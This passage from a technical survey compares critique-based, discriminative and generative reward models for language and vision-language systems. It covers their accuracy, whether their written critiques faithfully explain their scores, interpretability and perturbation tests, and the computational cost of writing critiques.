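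Averaging scores over several critiques made MM-RLHF-Reward's results worse, although Zhang and colleagues give no figures. They explain that sampled critiques are occasionally inaccurate, while the model's usual critique is already fairly good. Suppose three critiques of a good answer lead to scores of 2.6, 2.5 and 2.7, and a fourth falsely reports a serious error and leads to -3.0. The average is 1.2, so a worse answer that always scores 1.5 would win. If 5% of critiques are this bad, a single critique misleads the model 5% of the time, but 19% of averages over four critiques include at least one bad critique. The median of the four scores in the example is still 2.55, so a median might work better than an average here.

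Yu and colleagues had slightly more success averaging over 32 critiques per answer. In the version of Critic-RM trained on summarised critiques, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 91.6% on reasoning and from 94.5% to 95.9% on safety, but fell by half a point on ordinary chat. CLoud, which they retrained on the same preference pairs, also improved on reasoning and safety, but its accuracy on hard chat fell by 0.4 points. Averaging seems most useful when an answer contains a definite error that the model sometimes finds.

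### Filtering critiques before training

Critic-RM addresses the content of the critiques more directly, by removing or combining weak ones before the model learns from them. Yu and colleagues tested the resulting critiques on CriticBench, a benchmark that checks whether a critique correctly tells right solutions from wrong ones in mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. The next table sets these results, an F1 score in per cent, beside average accuracy on RewardBench:

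| Model | Critique quality | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, not trained as a judge | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| CLoud, retrained on the same pairs as Critic-RM | 81.9 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, highest-rated critiques | 87.9 | 90.5 |

Both Critic-RM versions write better critiques than CLoud and judge more accurately. But the untrained Llama model and CLoud differ by 3.6 points in accuracy even though their critiques are of nearly the same quality, so accuracy depends a good deal on how a model uses its critiques. Llama, as a generative judge, has no reward head. CriticBench also covers only reasoning tasks, while Critic-RM's largest gain over a discriminative model was on safety, from 83.8% to more than 94%.

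Critic-RM's accuracy fell when Yu and colleagues left out the filter, especially on hard chat, and when they left out the later refinement of the critiques. But its lead also depends partly on how the model was trained. With the same filtered critiques, accuracy fell when they kept the weights of the two losses constant or trained the scores first and the critiques afterwards.

The advantage held on data unlike the training pairs. On CrossEval, which tests abilities such as coding and tool use separately and in combination, the discriminative model averaged 70.1%, CLoud 72.0% and the two versions of Critic-RM 73.0% and 74.7%. With a tenth of the labelled pairs, Critic-RM also did better than a discriminative model trained on all of them. All these results come from one 70-billion-parameter base model, which could already write reasonable critiques. A weaker model might write too few good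 ones to select from.

### Stronger critics

The most direct way to vary critique quality is to change who writes the critiques. Ye and colleagues did this with six language models. They trained a separate reward model for each critic and also varied the base model. Command-35B is a base model without further tuning, and Command R is the same model after its developers had tuned it on instructions and a large amount of preference data. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent, averaged equally over the four sections:

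| Source of critiques | Llama-2-7B as base | Command-35B as base | Command R as base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critiques | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

On the two untuned base models, the strongest critics help most, and critiques by the smallest critic lower accuracy on Llama-2-7B. On Command R, every critic except GPT-4 Turbo makes the reward model worse. The break-even model predicts this pattern, since a reward model that already judges well needs better critiques to benefit. Ye and colleagues' explanation is similar: a model tuned on many preferences has less to gain.

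However, a critic's general strength doesn't fully predict the effect of its critiques. Critiques by Command R+ come second on both untuned models but last on Command R, where accuracy on reasoning drops from 90.3% to 72.8%.

The averages also hide poor results on ordinary chat. With only 5,000 training pairs, most of the reward models got 20 to 39% of the chat test pairs right, which is worse than guessing. With 10,000 training pairs, chat accuracy rose to about 91%. Critiques from the weakest critic, Llama-2-7B-Chat, raised Llama-2-7B's chat accuracy from 20.1% to 56.7%, but its average accuracy on the other three sections fell from 59.6% to 43.7%. The gain on chat masks much of that loss in the overall average.

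More preference data can partly replace good critiques. Starting from the 35-billion-parameter base model, 5,000 pairs with critiques by Command R+ worked as well as about 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18 to 1. With critiques by Command R, the ratio was about 12 to 1. When Ye and colleagues added Command R+ critiques to larger training sets, the advantage shrank and had largely disappeared at 200,000 pairs. But 5,000 pairs with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo did better than 200,000 pairs without any.

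Critiques from a strong model might help the reward model only by conveying the critic's own verdict. To test this, Ye and colleagues had Command R+ score the answers directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, or 36.9% if it wrote a critique first. A reward model built on Command-35B and given Command R+ critiques reached 81.4%. Ye and colleagues conclude that critiques do more than transfer the critic's knowledge. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because whole-number scores often tie and ties count as errors. Still, it suggests that a reward head can use distinctions in a critique that are missing from the critic's own score.

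### Whether generative models share the problem

Generative reward models often give the right verdict after a flawed critique. They have no separate head that could ignore the critique and score the answer. Each token depends on the text before it, so a false critique can push the model toward a wrong verdict, but the model can also draw on the answer itself while it writes the verdict.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs with written feedback from annotators. When the verdict was right, the critique was still flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a small open judge. Nearly all wrong verdicts followed flawed critiques. In mathematics, extremely few correct answers came from flawed solutions. A judge choosing between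 two responses can guess the right one, whereas a wrong method rarely produces the right number.

These figures allow a rough estimate of accuracy after a flawed critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks the right answer for about 82% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. If 26.1% of these correct verdicts have flawed critiques, those cases make up 21% of all pairs. Wrong verdicts make up another 18%, and nearly all of them have flawed critiques. Gemini's verdict is therefore right in about 21 of 39 cases with a flawed critique, or 54%. The same calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are right almost every time after a sound critique.

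The accuracy of generative judges correlates with the quality of their critiques, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a hard pair can lead to both a flawed critique and a wrong verdict. The measure of critique quality also counts a critique as flawed if it misses the main points of the human critique, even if it gives a different valid reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the critiques, was itself one of the judges being tested.

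Other evidence suggests that accuracy and critique quality are only loosely linked. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% for RRM-32B and 74.1% for Qwen3-14B. The reasons were wrong for 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. They then trained a version of Qwen3-14B that earned a reward only if both the verdict and the reasons were right. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this reduced the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 46.9% to 29.2%, but raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 76.3%. Accuracy rose more on RewardBench 2, from 88.1% to 92.0%, and did not rise on a third test.

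A critique consists of claims about the answers and a conclusion about which is better. A generative model's verdict closely follows the conclusion, but the conclusion may not follow from the claims. The model can favor the better answer, give a poor reason for it and still choose correctly. The results for UnifiedReward-Think are consistent with this, since it was almost as accurate without written reasoning as with it. A generative model therefore depends on its critique less than it would seem from the critique coming before the verdict, as does a semi-scalar model when its head relies on the answer.

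### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

If a model can reach the right verdict after a bad critique, rewarding only the verdict reinforces some bad critiques. Several methods from 2026 therefore reward the critique too, and two of them judge it against human critiques. Both train generative models, so their results aren't direct evidence of how the same reward would affect a semi-scalar model.

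Wang and colleagues first looked for a reliable way to check a critique. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time when it assessed the critique directly. When it compared the main points with those of a human critique, it was right 86% of the time. Their method, RM-NLHF, published in January 2026, uses this comparison in the reward:

```
reward = -1                if the format is invalid
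          0                if the verdict is wrong
          1 + λ × match    if the verdict is right
```

Match is 1 if the main points of the two critiques overlap enough (an F1 above 0.5) and 0 otherwise. Most preference pairs have no human critique, so a second reward model learns to predict the reward by training on the pairs that do. It keeps learning throughout training because its predictions would otherwise become less accurate as the judge's critiques change. Using human critiques where they existed and only the verdict elsewhere did worse than ignoring the critiques, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting rewards.

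Rewarding critiques reportedly raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 64.8%. But the seven scores behind the 64.8% figure average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2.

*EnGRICH*, from October 2026, keeps more of the detail in human critiques. One auxiliary model learns from 12,000 of them to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of points with each label, the quality of the critique is:

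```
quality = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)
```

In the kitchen table example, the key points might be that answer 1 names both objects, that answer 2 names both objects, and that answer 2 invents a newspaper. A critique that covers the first two points but omits the newspaper scores 4/5, or 0.8. If it says the newspaper is really there, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The formula weights every point equally, so a critique can score well even if it misses the one point that decides the pair. As in RM-NLHF, the quality score counts only if the verdict is right. When every attempt at a pair fails, the judge also revises one critique using the list of key points, without access to which answer is better.

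On seven benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of Gemma3-12B to 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for training on verdicts alone. With Qwen3-4B, the figures were 69.2% and 65.9%. In the same tests, RM-NLHF brought almost no benefit over training on verdicts alone, with 67.2% on Gemma3-12B and 66.3% on Qwen3-4B. The base models and data differed from those in the original work, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that the benefit is not assured. Simply imitating the human critiques raised Gemma3-12B from 63.1% without training to 65.2%, but lowered Qwen3-4B from 62.9% to 61.4%.

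Removing parts of the method from Gemma3-12B gave these results, in per cent:

| Version | Right verdicts with flawed critiques | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 17.1 | 70.3 |
| No revision of failed critiques | 19.9 | 69.3 |
| No critique supervision on pairs without human critiques | 22.1 | 67.4 |
| The model that lists key points stops learning early | 23.0 | 66.7 |
| No reward for critique quality | 25.8 | 68.2 |

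The complete method has the best critiques and the highest accuracy, but among the other four versions, better critiques don't always come with higher accuracy. Without any reward for critique quality, the critiques are the worst of all five versions, yet accuracy is higher than in two of the others. When the model that lists key points stops learning before the judge's training begins, accuracy falls slightly below the 67.4% achieved with verdicts alone, so a poor standard for critiques can lead to lower accuracy than no standard.

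Other recent methods don't use human critiques. *Judging the Justification* (2026) samples several judgments with the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the better-argued ones. *RightDiff* (2026) has the judge list the differences between the two answers, derive criteria from them, apply the criteria one by one and then decide. Its training also rewards the judge for finding the right differences. In the kitchen table example, the judge would have to list the newspaper as a difference before weighing it against the livelier prose.

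## Interpretability: what a score, a critique and a verdict explain

"Interpretable" has three meanings in work on reward models. It can mean that the model gives a readable reason, such as a sentence on why one answer is better. It can mean that the stated reason produced the judgment, which researchers call faithfulness. Or it can mean that developers can find and correct a systematic fault in the model, such as a preference for long answers. A model can have any of these properties without the other two.

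In the kitchen table example, the discriminative model scores the answers 2.3 and 1.1 and gives no reason, so there is no explanation to check for faithfulness. But a developer can test whether the newspaper lowered answer 2's score by deleting it and scoring the answer again. The semi-scalar model writes "Vivid, but there is no newspaper on the table" before it scores the answer at -0.7. The reason is readable and true, but the head may have given the low score because of the answer's length. The generative model gives a similar reason before its verdict, and it too may have favoured the shorter answer from the start. A developer who read only the critiques would not suspect a bias against long answers, because each critique gives a sensible reason.

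Papers that claim critiques make reward models more interpretable usually mean that the models give reasons people can read. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues object that scalar scores lack transparency and say that their critique-based model offers "enhanced interpretability". Their experiments measure how often the model ranks answers correctly, not how interpretable it is. Ankner and colleagues illustrate CLoud with an answer about how to improve reward models. The critique says that the answer's suggestions are correct but that it fails to mention generating critiques out loud, and the score is 0.379. A reader learns what the model found missing, but not how much the omission lowered the score, or whether it did.

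### Testing whether the score depends on the critique

To find out whether the reward head of a semi-scalar model ignores the critique and judges the answer directly, a tester can exchange the critiques of the two answers in a pair, leave everything else unchanged and have the head score both answers again. If the answers and the critiques make separate contributions to the gap between the scores, A and C, then:

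```
gap with own critiques      = A + C
gap with critiques swapped  = A - C

A = (own gap + swapped gap) / 2
C = (own gap - swapped gap) / 2
```

In the kitchen table example, the semi-scalar model's scores are 2.6 and -0.7, a gap of 3.3. If the swap changes the gap to -1.1, A is 1.1 and C is 2.2, so the critiques account for two thirds of the original gap. If the gap stays at 3.3, the head doesn't use the critiques, and if it becomes -3.3, the head relies on them entirely.

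A swap is a crude change because a complaint about a newspaper makes little sense next to an answer that doesn't mention one. The head may respond to that mismatch, so smaller edits are also needed. Paraphrasing the critique should leave the score unchanged, while changing "there is no newspaper" to "there is a newspaper" should raise it. A third edit keeps the disapproval but gives a false reason, such as "Vivid, but the mug is not blue". If the score stays at -0.7, the head probably responds to the critique's tone and not its content, so the critique shows only that the model judged the answer negatively.

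Nobody appears to have published this test for a semi-scalar model, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Human critiques made MM-RLHF-Reward more accurate overall but hardly helped on safety prompts. CLoud's judgments were worse when its head was trained on oracle critiques, which suggests that the critique matters. But changing the critiques barely changed the scores from Liu and colleagues' version. How much a head relies on critiques probably depends on the model and the type of prompt.

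A tester could borrow designs from research on related systems. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compared three kinds of critique in training data for problem solving: one that identifies the student's actual error, an equally specific one from an unrelated problem, and a fixed generic sentence. The unrelated critique is a useful control because it has the style of a good critique without the relevant content. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the three versions scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%, but the base model already scored 85.3%, so there was hardly any room for a difference. For the same reason, a swap test needs pairs that the head can't easily judge from the answers alone.

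*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a fact-checking model that can fill in missing text in any order, so testers can supply either the verdict or the justification and have the model write the other. When they supplied a wrong verdict, 44% of the justifications supported the right answer instead. When they supplied a corrupted justification, the verdict depended strongly on it. Yet in normal use, the model's verdict stabilized within the first few steps, and the model wrote most of the justification afterwards.

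A reason can therefore influence a judgment without being its original cause. In a semi-scalar model, the score might depend closely on the critique, while the critique results from a preference for short answers. A swap test would not detect this preference because it tests only how the critique affects the score.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

The most common test of generative models compares their stated reasons with human ones. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split the human-written reasons in HelpSteer3 into single points, such as "exceeds the length limit". They kept the response pairs that had three to seven points. Each of 19 models then listed five reasons and chose an answer. Another model matched these reasons to the human points, counting each reason for at most one point. The best models recovered only about 40%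 of the human points.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini recovered little more than half as many of the points made by human annotators. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, and both models correctly preferred the second of two sets. The human annotator had made four points, including that the first set was too long and never named the game. o3 found three of them, while o3-mini found none and instead praised the second set for its emoji and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters.

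In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues measured how often a right verdict comes with the wrong reason. Gemini-3-Pro merged the annotators' feedback on each HelpSteer3 pair into a reference judgment, picked out the facts that decided the preference, and checked whether the judge's reasons included them. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Judge | Accuracy | Right verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
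| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without thinking | 75.9 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 |

The judges differ by about five points in accuracy and by more than 50 points in how often their reasons are wrong. Gemini-3-Pro scores best, but it also wrote the references and did the checking. Lai and colleagues conclude that thinking before the verdict improves the reasons. This holds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gave wrong reasons more often with thinking on all three benchmarks.

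The rates also depend heavily on the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rate of 12.4% here and 26.1% in the RM-NLHF study, which also used HelpSteer3 but with a different reference and checker. Rankings within a study are therefore more informative than comparisons between studies.

### RightDiff: stating the difference before the verdict

*RightDiff*, from November 2026, tries to improve the judge's reasons by structuring how it reaches a judgment. The text-only judge has to support each difference it lists with quotations from both answers and mark it as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into rules that don't mention either answer and applies them to reach its verdict.

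In the kitchen table example, the invented newspaper would be a material difference between the answers, while the livelier prose would be immaterial. The rule might be "Mentions only objects that are in the photograph", and answer 1 would win under that rule.

A large model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote the training examples in four separate steps. It did not see the answers while it wrote the rules, so that it could not tailor a rule to an answer it already preferred. The developers discarded examples with the wrong winner or with quotations that did not appear in the answers. After the judge had learned to imitate 50,000 examples, they used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that it judged correctly in two to six out of eight attempts. The reward was:

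```
reward = verdict × (sum of match scores / number of reference points)
```

The verdict score is 1 if the judge picks the right answer and 0 otherwise. A second model matches the differences and rules that the judge lists one to one with the reference points, and claims beyond the number of reference points don't count. Without this limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

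The developers then tested the judge on HelpSteer3 pairs on which the annotators agreed. The results, in per cent, were:

| Version | Accuracy | Reference points recovered | Right verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 68.2 | 42.1 | 27.6 |
| Imitation only | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| + reinforcement learning on verdicts alone | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
| + verdict and match rewards added together | 75.8 | 71.4 | 9.8 |
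| + verdict and match rewards multiplied (RightDiff) | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy by 0.6 points but doubled the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons. It also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and resists polished style. An eight-billion-parameter version fell from 73.5% to 71.8% on that benchmark after training on verdicts alone, while the complete method reached 76.1%. Wang and colleagues also found that training on verdicts alone made the reasons less like human ones, and that rewarding the reasons as well raised the share of recovered points from 25% to 37%.

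The test somewhat favours RightDiff, because another Qwen model, Qwen3.7-Max, reconstructed the reference points from the HelpSteer3 data in RightDiff's own format. More fundamentally, agreement with human reasons doesn't show that the critique is faithful. Training rewards the judge for stating the expected difference, whether or not the verdict rests on it. In use, the judge sees both answers throughout, so it can still form a preference first and then list differences that support it.

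Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, come closer to testing faithfulness. They had judges compare summaries by language models with summaries by older software, and changed only the labels attached to them. The labels were absent, correct, reversed, or replaced with an official-looking badge that carried no information. Verdicts and explanations shifted substantially with the labels, although a judge that relies on the text should give the same ones each time. The method also detects explanations that change to suit a label while the verdict stays the same. For example, if answer 2 in the kitchen table example carried the label "expert", a judge might call its prose "rich" instead of "overdone".

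The remedy that worked best in their tests has the judge first write notes with quotations. The notes are then locked, and the judge scores from them alone. A semi-scalar model could do the same by hiding the answer from the reward head. The score would then depend on the critique by design, but the head could no longer correct for a bad one.

### What a discriminative model can reveal

A discriminative model writes no reasons, but developers have other ways to examine it. One is to give separate scores for separate qualities. ArmoRM, which Haoxiang Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. A small additional network sets the weight of each quality according to the prompt:

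```
score = w_1(x) × r_1(x, y) + w_2(x) × r_2(x, y) + ... + w_k(x) × r_k(x, y)
```

Suppose the weights for the kitchen table prompt are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for detail. Answer 1 gets 3.0 for accuracy and 1.0 for detail, a total of 2.4, and answer 2 gets 0.5 and 3.0, a total of 1.25. Accuracy adds 1.75 to the gap and detail reduces it by 0.6, so accuracy decided the comparison. This breakdown is exact, which a critique isn't guaranteed to be. But it doesn't include the newspaper, and a score's name describes only what the model learned to predict, so the "accuracy" score could also respond to length.

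Separate scores don't stop a reward model from being misled by style either. In *RightDiff*'s comparison, ArmoRM, which scores qualities separately, did better than the eight-billion-parameter RightDiff judge on RewardBench (90.4% to 86.1%) but worse on RM-Bench (67.7% to 76.1%), which tests for style bias. The main advantage of separate scores is that a developer can change the balance between qualities without retraining the whole model. *Pragma-VL* applies the same idea to a multimodal model, with parallel heads for safety and helpfulness.

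Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal states to predict something, such as which answer people prefer. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) covers 64 models, nine of them discriminative reward models. On the hard part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, 50 generative judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of pairs. Probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. Much of this comes from length, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. With the influence of length and other surface features removed, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The judges' internal states therefore contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

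The probes had no advantage on two tasks in which judges scored one answer at a time. Most discriminative models also score answers one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the probes would add for them.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not whether the model uses it. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore also edited internal states while the models ran. They located pathways that carry position and length bias, and a correction reduced bias by about half on held-out data. This is interpretability in the third sense, and it required no written reasons. They ran such tests on five discriminative models too, but the main figures come from 41 generative judges. They also found that a common shortcut, which estimates each component's importance without editing it, had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of actual edits.

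Sparse autoencoders aim at a finer breakdown. They approximate an internal state h as a sum of many possible features, of which only a few are active at once. With a linear reward head, each feature then has its own contribution to the score:

```
h ≈ f_1 × d_1 + f_2 × d_2 + ...
contribution of feature j to the score = f_j × (w · d_j)
```

Here, f_j is the strength of feature j, d_j its direction and w the weights of the head. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning, such as "names an object that is not in the image". But people have to infer that meaning from examples, and the formula doesn't show what in the answer activated the feature. Mukherjee and Sitaram used sparse autoencoders only as one of several approximations to compare with direct edits, and based their main findings on probes and edits.

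### Perturbation tests

A third approach treats the model as a closed box, changes the input and watches the score. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, look for falls in confidence that accuracy would not show. Suppose a typo in the question reduces the gap between the two kitchen table answers from 1.2 to 0.8. The model still ranks the pair correctly, but its confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.69. Over many pairs, the test computes:

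```
d_i         = confidence on original pair i - confidence on changed pair i
effect size = mean of d / standard deviation of d
t           = effect size × sqrt(number of pairs)
```

If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The program flips the signs at random many times and counts how often this produces a t as large as the real one. An average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 over 400 pairs gives an effect size of 0.25 and a t of 5, which would very rarely arise by chance. With 10,000 pairs and the same standard deviation, a fall of only 0.005 would give a t of 2.5, which is statistically significant but too small to matter. Reward Auditor therefore reports a fault only if the effect also exceeds a margin the user chooses.

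Zang and colleagues test ten kinds of change, from noise in the prompt to different styles of answer. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so they correct for the number of tests. They report that they found hidden weaknesses in reward models with this method, and that these weaknesses affected the language models trained with those reward models.

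The test checks for a fall in average confidence, so it can miss a change that raises confidence on half the pairs and lowers it on the rest. *DynaCF* (2026) instead uses the absolute change in the gap and records whether the ranking flips. It changes only surface features of the chosen answer, such as formatting, wordiness or tone. To explain an individual score, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes prompts that ask a language model to improve the lower-scoring answer in one named respect and leave the rest unchanged. If removing the newspaper raises answer 2's score above answer 1's, the newspaper was decisive.

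All these tests also work on generative and semi-scalar models, but they take less compute on discriminative ones, which need only a single pass per answer. The tests find only the faults that testers think to look for, whereas a critique can point to an unexpected one, as when o3-mini praised the emoji.

### What people gain from reading critiques

A critique makes a judgment easier to check. A reader can check the claim "there is no newspaper on the table" with a glance at the photograph, but with only a score they would have to compare both answers with the photograph. It is an open question for these models whether people do check, or simply trust a judgment more because it comes with an explanation. The experiments on CLoud, MM-RLHF-Reward and RightDiff measure accuracy, the quality of answers selected by the reward model or produced after training with it, or agreement with reference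 reasons, but not whether readers catch more wrong judgments.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak LLM judges often overrated wrong answers when another model's fluent reasoning accompanied them. Strong judges were more selective, but well-written, misleading reasoning could still fool them. People may react differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that a longer or more polished critique makes a reader less likely to be misled.

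A flawed critique is a stronger warning that the verdict is wrong when the judge's right verdicts usually have sound reasons. Suppose that every wrong verdict comes with a flawed reason, which is nearly true in the RM-NLHF study, and that the reader always notices the flaw. By Lai and colleagues' figures, RRM-32B gives the right verdict with a wrong reason on 44% of all pairs and the wrong verdict on 25%. A reader who spots a flawed reason should therefore still put the chance that the verdict is right at 64%, compared with 75% before reading the critique. For Gemini-3-Pro, which is rarely right for the wrong reasons, the chance falls from 78% to 17%.

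## Computational cost

Writing a critique takes time and computation every time a reward model judges an answer. A language model can read all the tokens in its input at once, layer by layer, because the whole input is available from the start. But it has to write a critique one token at a time, running through all its layers again for each new token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

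*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt et al., 2026) describes such differences with two quantities from the theory of parallel computing: work, the total number of operations, and depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Depth sets a lower limit on the running time, however much hardware is available.

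As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a reward model with seven billion parameters reads 1,800 tokens, of which 1,500 are the image and the question and 300 are the answer, and then writes a critique of 400 tokens:

```
reading:   2 × 7 billion × 1,800 = 2.5  × 10^13 operations
writing:   2 × 7 billion × 400   = 0.56 × 10^13 operations
```

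Writing the critique adds 22% to the computation, but it adds many more sequential steps. In a 28-layer model, reading the input takes 28 layer computations in sequence, and writing a 400-token critique adds another 11,200 because the model generates one token at a time. The rule of two operations per parameter per token leaves out the vision encoder and part of the attention computation, but it is accurate enough for this purpose. For the language model Qwen2-7B, it gives 14 billion operations per token, compared with the 13.1 billion used by Yang and colleagues.

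Writing the critique increases waiting time by much more than 22%. To write each token, a GPU must fetch every model weight from its memory. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 fetches about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 4.2 milliseconds and the critique at least 1.7 seconds. Reading the input takes about 0.05 seconds if the GPU runs at half its peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second. The judgment takes about 34 times as long with the critique as without it.

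This penalty shrinks when the model writes many critiques in parallel, because the GPU fetches the weights only once per step for all of them. Reading 16 answers takes about 0.8 seconds, and writing 16 critiques together takes about 1.9 seconds, hardly more than writing one. The semi-scalar model then takes three to four times as long as the discriminative one.

Memory is a smaller problem. While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these take about 57 kilobytes per token, or two gigabytes for 16 answers with critiques, compared with at least 14 gigabytes for the weights. But memory is scarcer during reinforcement learning, where a common setup described by Besta and colleagues uses four language models, including the reward model. A semi-scalar design with separate models for writing and scoring adds a fifth.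 Liu and colleagues built their version of CLoud this way, with two 27-billion-parameter models whose weights need 108 gigabytes instead of 54.

The assumed length of 1,800 tokens is modest. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the average input to Molmo2-4B was 2,636 tokens for images and 12,539 for video. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it was 4,896 for images and only 2,180 for video, because that model uses up to 16,384 tokens for a detailed image but at most 768 for a video frame. With an input of 12,539 tokens, a 400-token critique adds only 3% to the operations, but generating it still takes 400 steps.

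### Scoring 16 answers

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both require judging many answers to the same prompt. The next table extends the example to 16 answers, assuming a pairwise judge writes 800 tokens per comparison. The closest measured figure is about 750 tokens, the average output of two nine-billion-parameter judges that Jin and colleagues tested on generated images.

| Method | Judgments | Tokens read | Tokens written | Operations (10^14) |
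|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, all answers in one pass | 1 | 6,300 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Discriminative, one answer at a time | 16 | 28,800 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Semi-scalar | 16 | 28,800 | 6,400 | 4.9 |
| Pairwise generative, knockout | 15 | 31,500 | 12,000 | 6.1 |
| Pairwise generative, four reference answers | 64 | 134,400 | 51,200 | 26.0 |
| Pairwise generative, all pairs | 120 | 252,000 | 96,000 | 48.7 |

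Comparing all pairs of answers takes 12 times as many operations as scoring each answer separately with a discriminative model. More than half of those operations go to processing the same image and question 120 times. Software can avoid most of this repetition by storing the intermediate results for the beginning that the inputs share. This would also reduce the input tokens processed in separate discriminative scoring from 28,800 to 6,300, the same number as in joint scoring.

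Judging every pair in both orders, the usual remedy for position bias, doubles the comparisons to 240. Averaging over 16 critiques per answer, which barely helped CLoud, would raise the semi-scalar model's output to 102,400 tokens, more than a pairwise judge writes for all 120 pairs. A knockout needs few comparisons and suits best-of-N, where only the winner matters. But its four rounds must run in order, which takes 3,200 sequential generation steps, while a judge with enough hardware can compare all pairs at once in 800. A knockout also doesn't give reinforcement learning a full ranking.

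The method with reference answers comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*. The judge compares each new answer with a fixed set of answers written in advance, and the number of wins becomes the score. For m answers and n references, the counts are:

```
all pairs:           m × (m - 1) / 2
reference answers:   m × n
```

Comparing m answers with n references takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of answers only if n is less than (m - 1)/2, which means at most seven references for 16 answers. The saving grows with m because the number of pairs rises with the square of m, which the paper mistakenly gives as m log m. Going from 16 answers to 32 raises the number of pairs from 120 to 496 but only doubles the comparisons with references. However, using few references makes the scores coarse. With four references, an answer can have only zero to four wins, so many of the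 16 answers will tie.

Judging each answer once and using the probability of the verdict token as its score would take less compute, but Wang and colleagues found that this works poorly when the judge writes out its reasoning first. In one such judge, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9, so the score is of little use for telling which of two good answers is better.

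The judge can also be given all the answers in one prompt and pick the best. Yang and colleagues tested this with four answers, which replaces six pairwise comparisons with one judgment. On images, GPT-5 was about as accurate with direct selection (87.5%) as with pairs (87.1%). Direct selection lowered the accuracy of R1-Reward, which was trained only on pairs, from 58.8% to 40.0%, and that of the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 from 65.0% to 52.1%. DeepSeek-GRM was trained on prompts with varying numbers of answers. On two sets of text prompts with several answers each, its accuracy changed by at most half a point when it scored all the answers together instead of in pairs. A judge's accuracy on several answers at once therefore seems to depend on whether it was trained on that task.

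### Measured times

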